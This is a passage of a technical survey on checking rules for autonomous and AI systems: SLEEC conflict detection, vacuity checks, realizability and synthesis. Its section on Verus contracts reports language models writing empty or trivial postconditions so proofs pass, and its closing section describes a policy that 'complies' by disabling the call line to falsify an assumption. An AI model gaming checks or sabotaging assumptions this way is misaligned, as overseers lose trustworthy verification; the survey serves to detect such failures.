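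Situational conflicts are harder to compute because the solver has to find a history for which all continuations fail, while an ordinary satisfiability test looks for just one trace. N-Check simplifies the problem by using the time limits in SLEEC rules. If one rule requires an event within some period and other rules forbid it throughout that period, a violation is certain. The solver can therefore search for one history in which a rule is triggered while other rules already block its response. Every conflict it reports this way is real, but the method misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, in which no rule directly blocks a response. An empty report therefore doesn't prove that no situational conflict exists.

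### How many conflicts the tests find

Feng and colleagues evaluated N-Check on 233 rules from nine case studies, using the tool LEGOS-SLEEC. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. In each case, one or two technical stakeholders worked with one to four non-technical ones. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the tool.

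| Case study | Stage | Rules | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, help for elderly and disabled users | Deployed | 39 | 3 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | Design | 15 | 3 |
| AutoCar, priority for emergency vehicles | Design | 19 | 4 |
| BSN, body sensors for health monitoring | Prototype | 29 | 0 |
| DressAssist, help with dressing | Prototype | 31 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot, industrial robot arms | Prototype | 20 | 0 |
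| DAISY, emergency department triage | Prototype | 26 | 1 |
| DPA, checks of data processing agreements | Design | 26 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attentiveness | Prototype | 28 | 8 |

The tool found no vacuous conflicts and 20 situational ones, or about one for every twelve rules. Feng and colleagues think the manual review had probably removed any vacuous conflicts. This is plausible, since a rule that clashes with others every time it applies is easier to notice. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 environmental measures took particular values. Readers can easily miss such combinations. Three of the conflicts were in the rules for a system already in use.

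Analysing each case took between about 20 and 49 seconds on a laptop. The tool also found eight redundant rules, two instances of rules preventing the system from achieving one of its purposes, and 38 genuine gaps. The totals are less certain than the number of conflicts, because the results for the individual cases add up to 68 genuine problems and six false alarms, while the paper's abstract mentions 62 problems. A later description of the tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), reports 40 problems in 233 rules.

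All eight stakeholders co-authored the 2024 paper, although the group that wrote the rules was separate from the group that developed the method. The stakeholders said that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours, but there was no control group to test this. The study is good evidence that careful reviewers overlook situational conflicts, but weaker evidence of how often such conflicts occur in rules that other people write.

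Kolyakov and colleagues tested a new version of the tool that shows only the measures relevant to a conflict. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one situational conflict with the old version and one with the new. All four were faster with the new version, by 23 to 60 per cent. Two of them used the old version on ALMI and the new one on the driver-attentiveness system, and the other two did the reverse, which partly controls for one case being easier. But there were only four participants, and the new version also had a better editor, so the shorter explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

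A 2024 study found no situational conflicts in the body sensor network's rules, but a later study found one. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, described the system's ethical, functional and adaptation goals in a common model and translated them automatically into SLEEC rules. One rule requires the system to pursue outdoor monitoring within 300 seconds of starting it. Another forbids it to pursue outdoor monitoring once it has applied a patient's new consent to partial tracking only. If the new consent takes effect while outdoor monitoring is under way, the system can't obey both rules. The two studies used different rules, so the earlier result may still be correct. The test can find conflicts only between written requirements, and this conflict involves a functional requirement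 that a list of ethical rules might well omit.

### Deadlines and real-time requirements

Engineers of cars and other physical systems face the same problem with deadlines. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) notes that ISO 26262, an automotive standard, makes consistency mandatory for requirements specifications, both within each requirement and between requirements. The paper lists several formal definitions of consistency from earlier work, but none applies directly to traffic sequence charts, the notation it studies. A verifier that reports a set of requirements as "consistent" should therefore state which definition it used.

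For requirements with deadlines, one such definition is rt-consistency (real-time consistency). A set of requirements is rt-consistent if every finite history that has not yet violated any of them can continue forever without violating one. This is close to the absence of situational conflicts, but it also covers histories that don't end with a trigger.

A rule that requires C within five hours of B is not rt-consistent with a rule that forbids C for ten hours after A. If B happens an hour after A, the system has not yet broken either rule but will have to break one. A test that looks for a single trace satisfying both rules would still pass them, because A or B may never happen in that trace.

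*Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) shows how a model checker can test for rt-consistency. It represents the requirements as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and uses CTL, a temporal logic that can express "from here, some continuation exists". LTL can't, because each LTL formula describes a single trace. The paper also studies partial consistency, a weaker notion that trades off the number of inconsistencies detected against the amount of computation. Its preliminary experiments were encouraging, but it left large realistic cases to future work, so it has no industrial figure to compare with the 20 conflicts in 233 SLEEC rules.

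## Checking whether a requirement was met only vacuously

Once the premises and requirements have passed these tests, the developers can verify a policy. The policy may still pass vacuously, for example because a rule's trigger never occurs, and such a pass shows nothing about the policy.

Suppose the modeller connects the call input c to a dead line, so that c is false on every trace of the world model. The premises are consistent and R1 to R4 can all hold, so a search for one satisfying trace doesn't reveal the error. The verifier confirms R2, G(c → r), and would do so even for a robot that can't move. The rule-by-rule test would detect the dead line if the developers ran it together with the world model, but it can't detect a vacuous pass caused by the policy.

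### From antecedent failure to a general definition

Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 as antecedent failure, the antecedent being the if-part of a rule. Beer and colleagues generalised it to other kinds of formula in 1997. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates their definition, under which a requirement φ passes vacuously in a model K if φ holds in K and contains some part ψ that can be replaced with any other formula without changing the result. With the dead line, R2 passes vacuously because any formula could replace r, so even G(c → ¬r) holds.

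The definition also covers passes in which the trigger occurs. If the robot never leaves the room, R2 would hold with any condition in place of c, so the patients' calls play no role in the pass.

### Replacing one part at a time

*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) extended the work of Beer and colleagues from a limited set of formulas to CTL\*, a logic that includes both LTL and CTL. Nobody can try every possible replacement, but the paper's method needs only one for each part, chosen by the part's polarity. A part has positive polarity if it stands under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if the number is odd. Since c → r is short for ¬c ∨ r, r is positive and c is negative in R2.

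Replacing a positive part with false, or a negative part with true, produces the strictest formula that any replacement can give. For the dead line, the check of r in R2 goes like this:

1. The verifier confirms that G(c → r) holds.
2. Since r is positive, we replace it with false, which gives G(c → false). This is the same as G ¬c, "no call ever comes".
3. The verifier confirms that G(c → false) holds too, because c is never true.
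4. False implies every formula, so G(c → anything) also holds. The pass didn't depend on r and is therefore vacuous.

If the line works, a call comes on some trace, so G(c → false) fails. Replacing r with false therefore changes the result, which means the requirement was not met vacuously.

The stricter formula is often called a witness formula. (Some papers use the term for its opposite, in this case "a call comes on some trace".) The care robot's four rules have seven:

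| Rule | Replacement | Witness formula | If it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | p by true | G ¬r | The robot never enters, whatever the light shows. |
| R1 | r by true | G ¬p | The light is never on. |
| R2 | c by true | G r | The robot never leaves, whether or not anyone calls. |
| R2 | r by false | G ¬c | No call ever comes. |
| R3 | r by true | GF false | There are no traces at all. |
| R4 | r by true | G l | The robot writes in the log at every step. |
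| R4 | l by false | G ¬r | The robot never enters, so it has nothing to log. |

A robot that never enters the room passes R1 and R4 vacuously. R3 can't pass vacuously in a model that has at least one trace, because no trace satisfies GF false. If the verifier confirms GF false, the premises contradict each other or the policy can't produce any trace that satisfies them.

### Interesting witnesses

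A witness formula is also useful when it fails. The model checker returns a counterexample to G ¬c, which is a trace on which a patient calls. R2 holds on every trace of the system, so the robot answers the call on this one. This trace is called an interesting witness, and the clinician can read it to see what the robot does when somebody calls.

Beer and colleagues could produce interesting witnesses only for formulas about all possible futures. In 2004, Gurfinkel and Chechik extended these witnesses to all of CTL in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* and argued that vacuity detection should accompany every model-checking run. They also studied whether several parts of a requirement can be irrelevant at once. Suppose the line is dead and the robot never leaves the room. R2 still holds if we replace r with false, because nobody calls, and it still holds if we replace c with true, because the robot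 is always there. It fails if we make both replacements together. If an engineer repairs the line, R2 will still pass vacuously, this time because of the policy, so the engineer has to rerun the check after each repair.

When a policy is too complex to verify on every trace, developers test it on recorded or simulated traces instead. A trace on which no patient calls does not test R2. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds such traces. For requirements with deadlines, the algorithm first computes the period in which a trigger can affect the result. In one of the paper's examples, nested time limits mean that a trigger counts only between times 5 and 8. A trace on which the trigger occurs only at time 10 doesn't test the requirement, although a simple search would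 find the trigger.

### The cost of the extra runs

Each witness formula needs its own check, so R1 to R4 need seven extra runs. The number of parts grows with the length of the requirement, and each run checks a formula of roughly that length, so the total work can grow with the square of the length.

In practice, the time a vacuity check adds varies widely. Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, built a thorough check into one of Intel's verification tools and measured it on seven properties of processor designs. One property had five witness formulas, and checking them took 2,051 seconds, hardly more than the 1,936 seconds needed to verify the property itself. Another had only four, but checking them took 16,132 seconds, compared with 611 for the property. The largest property had 129 witness formulas, and the tool timed out on them after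 about 67,000 seconds, although it had verified the property in 5,429.

A bounded model checker, which looks for counterexamples up to a given length, was sometimes much faster. It took 25 seconds to refute the four witness formulas that had taken 16,132 seconds. Bounded checking works well when a pass is not vacuous, because every witness formula then has a counterexample. It can't confirm a vacuous pass, since a longer counterexample might exist. The bounded checker was still running after eight hours on the four properties that appeared to have irrelevant parts.

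Researchers have also found ways to share work between runs. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) checks a CTL requirement and all its witness formulas in a single pass. States that satisfy a stricter formula also satisfy the original, so the result for one gives a starting point for the other. The whole check usually took about as long as verifying the requirement alone. *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, 2007) uses the proof from a successful bounded run to find some of the irrelevant variables without a new run.

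Developers who want only a yes-or-no answer can limit the check to single symbols, because if a large part is irrelevant, so is every symbol inside it. Armoni and colleagues advise checking larger parts as well, which at most doubles the number of runs. In one of their designs, a wrong assumption about the environment held a signal at false. Replacing the whole expression that contained the signal gave a short witness formula that made the mistake obvious, while replacing one symbol deep inside the requirement gave a long one that was much harder to interpret.

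### Parts that occur more than once

The method works for a single occurrence of a part, but a part that occurs twice can be positive in one place and negative in the other. Suppose someone mistypes R4, G(r → l), as G(r → r). The mistyped rule holds in every system, so it requires nothing. Replacing the second r with false gives G ¬r, which fails because the robot sometimes enters. Replacing the first r with true gives G r, which fails because the robot sometimes leaves. Each occurrence therefore seems to matter, and the check misses the mistake.

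Replacing both occurrences with the same constant would catch this case, but it also raises false alarms. For example, the rule G(r → X r), where X means "at the next step", requires the robot to stay in the room once it has entered. Many policies break this rule, but replacing both r's with true, or both with false, gives a formula that holds in every system.

Armoni and colleagues solve this with trace vacuity. They replace every occurrence of the part with a new variable x, which can be true or false at each step regardless of everything else. The part is irrelevant if the requirement holds for every sequence of values of x. G(x → x) always holds, so the mistyped rule is vacuous. G(x → X x) fails when x is true at one step and false at the next, so the rule about staying in the room is not vacuous in r. The model checker only has to add x to the model as a free variable. This check has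 the same complexity as ordinary LTL model checking.

Extending the definition of Beer and colleagues to several occurrences gives a different answer from trace vacuity in some models. Suppose a model contains only r, and r is true at every step. Every LTL formula built from r is then either true at every step or false at every step, so G(r → X r) stays true whichever formula replaces r, and it counts as vacuous. If we add the privacy light p to the model, and p goes from on to off at some point, replacing r with p gives G(p → X p), which fails. The requirement then no longer counts as vacuous, although neither it nor the robot has changed. Under trace vacuity, the requirement is non-vacuous in both models.

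Checking for trace vacuity doesn't replace checking each occurrence separately. In this example the robot never leaves the room, so G(true → X r) holds, which means the first r is irrelevant on its own. Trace vacuity misses this because it changes both occurrences together. Armoni and colleagues therefore recommend both checks.

Trace vacuity has a similar weakness for requirements about branching futures. In CTL, AX means "at every possible next step" and AG means "always, on every possible future", so the formula AG(AX l ∨ AX ¬l) requires that the robot's next log decision is always already settled. In a model whose only state leads back to itself, each step has one possible successor. The formula therefore holds whatever values a new variable x takes in place of l, and it counts as vacuous. Splitting the state into two identical copies, each of which can lead to either copy, gives a model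 that satisfies the same CTL formulas as the original. But x can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so the formula can fail with x in place of l and no longer counts as vacuous.

Models that no such formula can distinguish are called bisimilar. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik count a pass as vacuous only if the requirement holds for every choice of x in every bisimilar model. By this definition, the formula about the log is not vacuous in either model. The check is computationally hard in general (EXPTIME-complete for CTL), but for many practical formulas it reduces to ordinary model checking. For LTL the definition coincides with trace vacuity, which is simpler, so trace vacuity is enough for the care robot's rules.

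### Requirements that the environment alone makes true

The dead line makes R2 true under any policy. The verifier can test for this by removing the policy and letting the robot's outputs take any value at any step. If the requirement still holds, the environment alone makes it true, so the pass is not evidence about the policy.

This test and vacuity detection give different results. Suppose the requirements include G ¬(c ∧ p), which the building's wiring already guarantees. Calls come and the light goes on, but never at the same step. Replacing either c or p with true makes the formula fail, so the pass isn't vacuous, yet the robot contributes nothing to it. Conversely, the robot that never leaves the room passes R2 vacuously because of its own policy, and another robot in the same building could fail R2. Simmonds and colleagues list looking for guarantees that come from the environment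 as a separate sanity check, alongside vacuity detection and checks for overconstrained models.

Vacuity often results from the premises, even when they are consistent. At Intel, Armoni and colleagues found vacuity checks most effective when engineers had simplified a design or added assumptions to make model checking feasible, and in doing so had removed an important part of the model. An AI system's environment is harder to model than a processor's, so engineers will probably have to simplify it more.

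### Specifications that are vacuous in every system

A specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Developers can check for this before they have a policy or a world model. Dokhanchi and colleagues first rewrite the requirements so that negations apply only to single symbols. Then they replace one occurrence of a symbol (and its negation, if it has one) with false. If the whole specification implies the altered requirement, the specification is inherently vacuous.

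To apply this to {R2, R6}, we rewrite R2 as G(¬c ∨ r) and replace r with false, which gives G ¬c. R2 and R6 together imply G ¬c, so every system that satisfies both satisfies R2 vacuously. N-Check reports this problem as a vacuous conflict.

Inherent vacuity doesn't always indicate a conflict. In {R2, R5}, replacing ¬c with false turns R2 into G r, which is R5. The robot can obey both rules by staying in the room, and R2 is redundant.

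An unsatisfiable specification implies every formula, so every part of it is irrelevant. A formula that is always true is also vacuous in every model. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore check for both problems first, then for redundant requirements, and then for vacuity.

Their survey of people who know temporal logic shows how easily one can write a requirement that is always true. Respondents had to formalise the statement that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds". If the speed is ever 100 or less during those 30 seconds, the if-part is false at that moment and the requirement holds, so a car that never moves would pass. If the speed is over 100 throughout, the requirement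 holds at the start.

Numerical conditions can hide inherent vacuity. For example, a requirement might be that within 10 seconds the speed is over 100, or within another 10 seconds it is over 80. The first condition is superfluous because any speed over 100 is also over 80. A tool that treats the two conditions as unrelated symbols can't detect this. Dokhanchi and colleagues split the speeds into ranges that don't overlap, "over 100" and "over 80 but at most 100", and rewrite the requirement using these ranges. The number of ranges can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

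### How common vacuous passes are

In the experience of Beer and colleagues at IBM, typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Theirs is the best-known figure, and Gurfinkel and Chechik quote Beer and colleagues, as do Armoni and colleagues. However, it comes from one industrial group in the 1990s, and the quoted passage gives no counts. It also covers only first runs, before engineers have corrected their early mistakes.

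Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 CTL formulas on 88 models. Of the 470 formulas that passed, 100 (about 21 per cent) passed vacuously, and these occurred in 35 of the models. The similarity to IBM's figure is partly coincidental, because the models were not all new designs and the check was stricter than IBM's. The method of Beer and colleagues applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and found only 34 vacuous passes, in eight models.

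Of the 2,880 witness formulas, 547 (19 per cent) passed. Five models account for 335 of these, so the percentage would probably be quite different for another collection.

In one case study, a floating-point multiplier was required to produce a valid output whenever a calculation started with two valid inputs. The researchers made 24 replacements in this requirement, and it still passed after 20 of them. By examining these, they found that the model of the environment never set one of the multiplier's inputs, and that an overflow could make the most significant bit of the exponent wrong. They also found that the output was always valid, so the condition about valid inputs was unnecessary. The older method reported no problems with this model. In another circuit, which averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream, the thorough check found no errors but showed that the designers could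 have proved a stronger requirement.

### Contracts that language models write

When a language model writes both the specification and the proof, it can easily succeed by writing a vacuous specification. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VerusEval* for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In Verus, a function's specification is a contract with a precondition, which describes the inputs the function accepts, and a postcondition, which describes what the function guarantees about its output. Verus checks the program against the contract, but it can't check whether the contract captures what the program is meant to do.

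Wang and colleagues ran four workflows with five language models on 762 programming tasks and obtained 13,716 files. Verus accepted 7,134, and the researchers analysed the 7,081 that contained the function the task asked for. For each one, they used Verus to attempt two proofs, one that no input satisfies the precondition, which has the same effect as contradictory premises, and one that every output satisfies the postcondition. At least one proof succeeded for 104 files, or 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of these had empty postconditions.

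The 1.5 per cent figure is much lower than 20 per cent, but the test is also much narrower. It detects a contract only if a whole precondition or postcondition is trivial, while Kupferman and Vardi's method examines every part. A postcondition with one useful clause and five irrelevant ones therefore passes. Verus may also fail to prove that a trivial postcondition is trivial, so the figure is a lower bound.

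The rate of empty postconditions depends strongly on the workflow. With GPT-4o and example solutions in the prompt, Verus accepted 77.0 per cent of the files from a workflow called AutoVerus and 73.4 per cent from one called StarVerus. But among the contracts that the researchers could score, including those in files that Verus rejected, about 12.6 per cent from AutoVerus had an empty postcondition, against 0.4 per cent from StarVerus. A developer who compared only acceptance rates would choose the workflow that produced more empty postconditions. GPT-4o is an old model, and the study doesn't show how often the strongest current models write empty postconditions.

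Contracts that are too weak without being empty are a larger problem. One function in the study should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the output to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to belong to the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9]. Every part of this contract restricts the output, so a vacuity check finds nothing wrong. Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted files passed all three of the study's semantic checks, which were a vacuity check, concrete test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. Many of the others may still be correct, since the comparison flags a contract whenever Verus fails to find a proof.

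The reference contracts had faults too. Automatic screening selected 61 of the 762 for review, and the reviewers identified 36 probable defects, including six vacuous contracts.

### When a vacuous pass is harmless

Vacuous passes don't always point to a real problem, contrary to IBM's claim. Purandare and Somenzi describe a model of philosophers who sit around a table and share chopsticks with their neighbours. A philosopher can hold the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. The requirement is that a philosopher who holds "right" or "both" must not have a neighbour on that side who holds "left" or "both". If the model records each chopstick in a separate yes-or-no variable, part of the requirement is unnecessary, and the check reports a vacuous pass. Removing that part leaves an equivalent requirement, so the report has no practical value.

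*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that studies have found engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also need algorithms that take a lot of computation, so users can wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

A vacuous pass can also be intended. Suppose a rule requires the robot to leave the room if its battery overheats, and the world model includes evidence that this battery can't overheat. The rule passes vacuously, and the people who wrote it may keep it as a precaution. The guarantee then depends on the evidence about the battery, because nobody has tested how the robot would respond. A policy may also prevent a trigger on purpose, which may be good or bad, depending on the trigger.

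To decide whether a vacuous pass matters, developers can show the witness formula to people who know the system. A witness formula that holds is a fact about the model, often a surprising one. The clinician will know that "no call ever comes" is false of a real care home. If the witness formula is "the robot never enters the room", the auditor who wrote R4 may see no problem, since an empty log is then accurate. The clinician will disagree, so the developers should not ask only whoever wrote the rule that passed vacuously.

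### Why a non-vacuous pass does not show consistency

Suppose the world model contains only the repeating three-step trace from the first section, in which the robot enters and writes in the log exactly when there is a call. The model passes R1 to R4. None of the seven witness formulas holds, because calls come, the light goes on, the robot enters and leaves, and it doesn't write in the log at every step. All four passes are therefore non-vacuous.

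The specification is still unrealizable, but vacuity detection does not reveal this because it checks one requirement at a time in one system. It shows that the triggers of R1 and R2 each occur, but the two rules conflict only when both triggers occur together, which never happens in this model.

A developer who suspects this can use the model checker to test whether G ¬(c ∧ p) holds. It does hold here, so the model never includes a case where privacy and clinical care conflict. This check won't reveal the conflict between R2 and R3, which arises only if a call never ends. To find that conflict, the developer would have to suspect it first, then check separately whether the model allows a call that never ends.

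## Checking whether any policy can comply

{R2, R3} passes every satisfiability test, and in the three-step world model both rules also pass non-vacuously. Yet no policy can keep both rules if the call button jams. To find such a conflict, the verifier has to check all policies against everything the environment might do.

### One failing policy or all of them

Suppose the developers test the policy r = c ("be in the room exactly when there is a call") on R1 and R2. The model checker returns a trace in which the robot responds to a call by walking in while the privacy light is on. When they change the policy to r = c ∧ ¬p, it returns a trace with the same inputs in which the patient gets no answer. Each counterexample looks like a bug in the policy, and neither shows whether a third policy could satisfy both requirements.

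*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes verification from synthesis. Verification checks a given strategy and returns counterexamples if it fails. Synthesis looks for a strategy that satisfies the specification, and returns either the strategy or evidence that none exists. Developers whose AI system is a trained neural network may have no use for a synthesized policy, but they can still run synthesis to find out whether any policy can comply.

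A realizability check determines whether any policy can satisfy the specification. A positive result proves that such a policy exists, but training may never find it. A negative result rules out every policy with the same inputs and outputs in the same world model, including any network the developers might train later.

### Realizability as a game

Realizability is defined by a game between the environment and the policy. At each step the environment chooses c and p, then the policy chooses r and l, and play goes on forever. The policy wins if the resulting trace satisfies all the requirements, and the specification is realizable if some policy always wins. A guarantee for every trace has to cover those on which patients and staff happen to make the robot fail, even though they aren't trying to.

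Whether a requirement is realizable can depend on whether the system or the environment moves first. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) uses the convention that the system moves first. One of its examples requires an input i to be true exactly when an output o is true. The environment can always set i to the opposite of o, so the requirement is unrealizable. If the environment moved first, the system could meet the requirement by copying i.

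The care robot sees the call before it moves. If its sensors were one step late, it would have to choose r without knowing c, and {R2, R3} would be unrealizable even in a home where every call ends after one step. R3 requires the robot to be outside at some point, and a call at that step would break R2.

### The algorithm for safety requirements

For safety requirements, a short algorithm solves the game. Each state records whatever the rules and the world model need to know about the past. The algorithm keeps a set X of states that still look safe:

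1. Put every state into X.
2. Remove each state in which some input leaves the policy without a permitted output that leads to a state in X.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

If the initial state is still in X at the end, the requirements are realizable, and a winning policy chooses, at every step, a permitted output that leads to a state in X. If the initial state has been removed, the environment can force a violation. With finitely many states the algorithm must stop, because every pass but the last removes at least one state. Researchers call the states that survive one pass the controllable predecessors of X, and the final set a greatest fixed point, since another pass would leave it unchanged.

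R1 and R2 concern only the current step, so a single state is enough for {R1, R2}. These are its four possible inputs:

| Call | Light | Permitted values of r |
|---|---|---|
| No | Off | True or false |
| No | On | False |
| Yes | Off | True |
| Yes | On | None |

The last input has no permitted output. The first pass therefore removes the only state, nothing is left, and {R1, R2} is unrealizable.

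Other conflicts appear only after several passes. Suppose the world model gives the robot a battery with levels 0, 1 and 2. A step in the room uses one unit, a step outside restores one, and a robot with an empty battery can't be in the room. In a check of R2 alone, the first pass removes level 0, where the robot can't answer a call. The second removes level 1, because answering a call there leads to level 0. The third removes level 2, because answering a call there leads to level 1. R2 is therefore unrealizable with this battery, and three calls in a row are enough to violate it. R2 is also unrealizable with a larger battery, but the check takes more passes to show it.

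Now suppose the world model also excludes calls at two consecutive steps. A robot that starts with a full battery can answer a call, go outside, and recover the unit before the next call can come. The algorithm keeps the full-battery state this time, so R2 is realizable even though neither the rule nor the robot has changed.

### Liveness requirements

R3 is a liveness property, so no single step can break it, and checking it requires a different algorithm with two nested loops. The inner loop collects the states from which the policy can force a step outside the room in finite time. The outer loop discards all other states and runs the inner loop again, because the policy must be able to force such steps repeatedly without leaving the remaining states.

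For {R2, R3}, the inner loop first searches for states from which the policy can ensure that the robot is outside at the next step, whatever the input. There are none, because the input may be a call, which requires the robot to be in the room. The inner loop's set therefore stays empty, the outer loop discards every state, and the pair is unrealizable.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a similar conflict in an arbiter, a component that shares one resource between two processes. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant anything while an external signal is off. The specification is satisfiable, but no policy can comply if the environment makes one request and then keeps the signal off forever. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) ran into the problem with a Lego forklift that was supposed to keep delivering cargo forever. Because obstacles could keep blocking it,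 Maoz and Ringert weakened the requirement to excuse the forklift while something blocks its way or somebody has pressed the emergency button.

### What the check costs

For full linear temporal logic, deciding realizability can take doubly exponential time, much longer than checking satisfiability or verifying a single policy. A policy has to choose each output before later inputs arrive, so the states of the game must record every way the formula could still come out true. As Heim and Dimitrova note, the standard construction can produce a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Even without the constants, 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds four billion at n = 5.

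Many tools therefore accept only a fragment of the logic called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Each assumption or requirement in a GR(1) specification can be a condition on the start, a safety rule relating one step to the next, or a liveness rule of the form GF φ. R1 to R4 all fit. Checking takes time at most quadratic in the number of states. That number can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the total time is singly rather than doubly exponential.

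According to Maoz and Ringert, GR(1) covers most of the well-known patterns that engineers use in specifications, though some need a translation. For example, the rule "every lift command is eventually acknowledged" doesn't have the form GF φ, but a tool can add a variable that records whether an acknowledgement is outstanding and use it to express the rule.

In some settings, no algorithm can always determine whether a policy can comply. Heim and Dimitrova note that realizability is undecidable for programs with unbounded data such as integers. Kress-Gazit and Torfah say the same of distributed systems and of systems with incomplete information, such as two robots on a ward that can't see what each other sees. For safety properties, a procedure that tries longer and longer input sequences can confirm that such a system is unrealizable, but if a policy exists, the procedure may run forever.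 A verifier that has found neither a policy nor a proof that none exists must report the answer as unknown.

### How the verdict depends on the world model

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked next to such a line, a self-driving car may have to break one of the two rules, unless the lane is wide enough for both cars and the gap. Lane width is part of the world model, and so is the parked vehicle's behaviour, because a car that waits for it to leave can obey both rules. The conflict becomes unavoidable only if the car must also reach its destination and the other vehicle may stay there forever.

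Replacing the adversary with a chance process can change whether a policy can comply. Suppose a call comes at each step with probability 0.01, independently of other steps. The policy r = c satisfies R2 on every trace and breaks R3 only if, from some step on, calls never stop. The probability of n calls in a row from any given step is 0.01ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability that calls never stop from that step is zero. Summing over all possible starting steps still gives zero. The policy therefore satisfies R2 and R3 with probability 1, although {R2, R3} is unrealizable against an adversary who calls forever.

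Both verdicts are correct. The endless call is a trace of the probabilistic model too, but it has probability zero. Because R3 sets no deadline, the result also gives little information about charging in practice. If the probability of a call were 0.99 per step, r = c would still satisfy both rules with probability 1, but the robot would be outside for only one step in a hundred on average.

The independence assumption matters far more than the figure of 0.01. Suppose that at each step there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the call button jams for good. Sooner or later it will jam, with probability 1, and from then on no policy can keep both R2 and R3. The probability of satisfying both over an endless trace drops from 1 to 0 for every policy, because of a fault that may never have appeared in the care home's records. (Over a limited period, useful numerical bounds may still exist,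 as a later section explains.)

Chance doesn't help with {R1, R2} in this way, because a single coincidence of call and light breaks a rule for good.

Guaranteed-safe AI allows a mixture of the two views, since its world models may contain a set of probability distributions for each step. Suppose the modellers know only that the probability of a call, given the history so far, is at most one half. Even if an adversary chooses the exact value at each step, n calls in a row have a probability of at most 0.5ⁿ, so r = c still satisfies R2 and R3 with probability 1. If the set also allows a probability of 1, the adversary can once again keep calling forever.

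A policy that is optimal against chance may also be needlessly weak against an adversary. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) warn about this in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, where they discuss Markov decision processes, the usual models for decisions under chance. With R3 alone, for example, a robot that never enters the room satisfies the specification on every trace, while the policy r = c satisfies it only with probability 1. A tool that compares probabilities rates the two as equally good. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues suggest using the probabilistic model either where the adversarial game is already lost or to choose among policies that all win it.

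An adversarial model is the safer choice when people may test the system's limits on purpose, or when nobody has data on how often an event occurs. But like any overapproximation, it can make workable requirements unrealizable.

### Compliance by sabotage

The usual response to an unrealizable specification is to add assumptions about the environment. For the arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah make the specification realizable by assuming that the external signal comes on again and again, though they caution that this may not be realistic. A specification with added assumptions has the form "assumptions imply requirements", which a policy can satisfy by making an assumption false.

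The care home could run into this while trying to prevent a vacuous pass. A dead call line lets any robot pass R2, so a careful modeller might add the assumption GF c, "calls come again and again". Suppose the robot can also switch the call line off for good, perhaps for maintenance. The specification is now GF c → (R1 ∧ R2), and this policy satisfies it:

- Be in the room exactly when there is a call.
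- If a call ever comes while the light is on, switch the line off.

On traces where the call and the light never coincide, the robot keeps both rules. On all other traces, it breaks R1 once and then prevents any further calls, so GF c is false and the implication is true. The set {R1, R2} is unrealizable by itself, but the verifier now reports that a policy complies.

The earlier check on premises doesn't catch this because it looks for only one trace of the policy that satisfies them. It finds a trace on which patients call repeatedly with the light off and the robot behaves correctly.

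In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) recommend removing each assumption in turn and checking whether the specification remains realizable. They use this test to find superfluous assumptions, but it can also reveal suspicious ones. Without GF c, the care robot's two rules, R1 and R2, are unrealizable again, even though more calls can't make them any easier to keep. When an assumption makes a specification realizable without giving the system any real help, sabotage is a likely explanation.

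Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare the problem to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. In their technical example, the environment must keep sending requests but may not repeat a request until the system has granted it. The system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the specification, because after one request the environment has to break one of its two assumptions.

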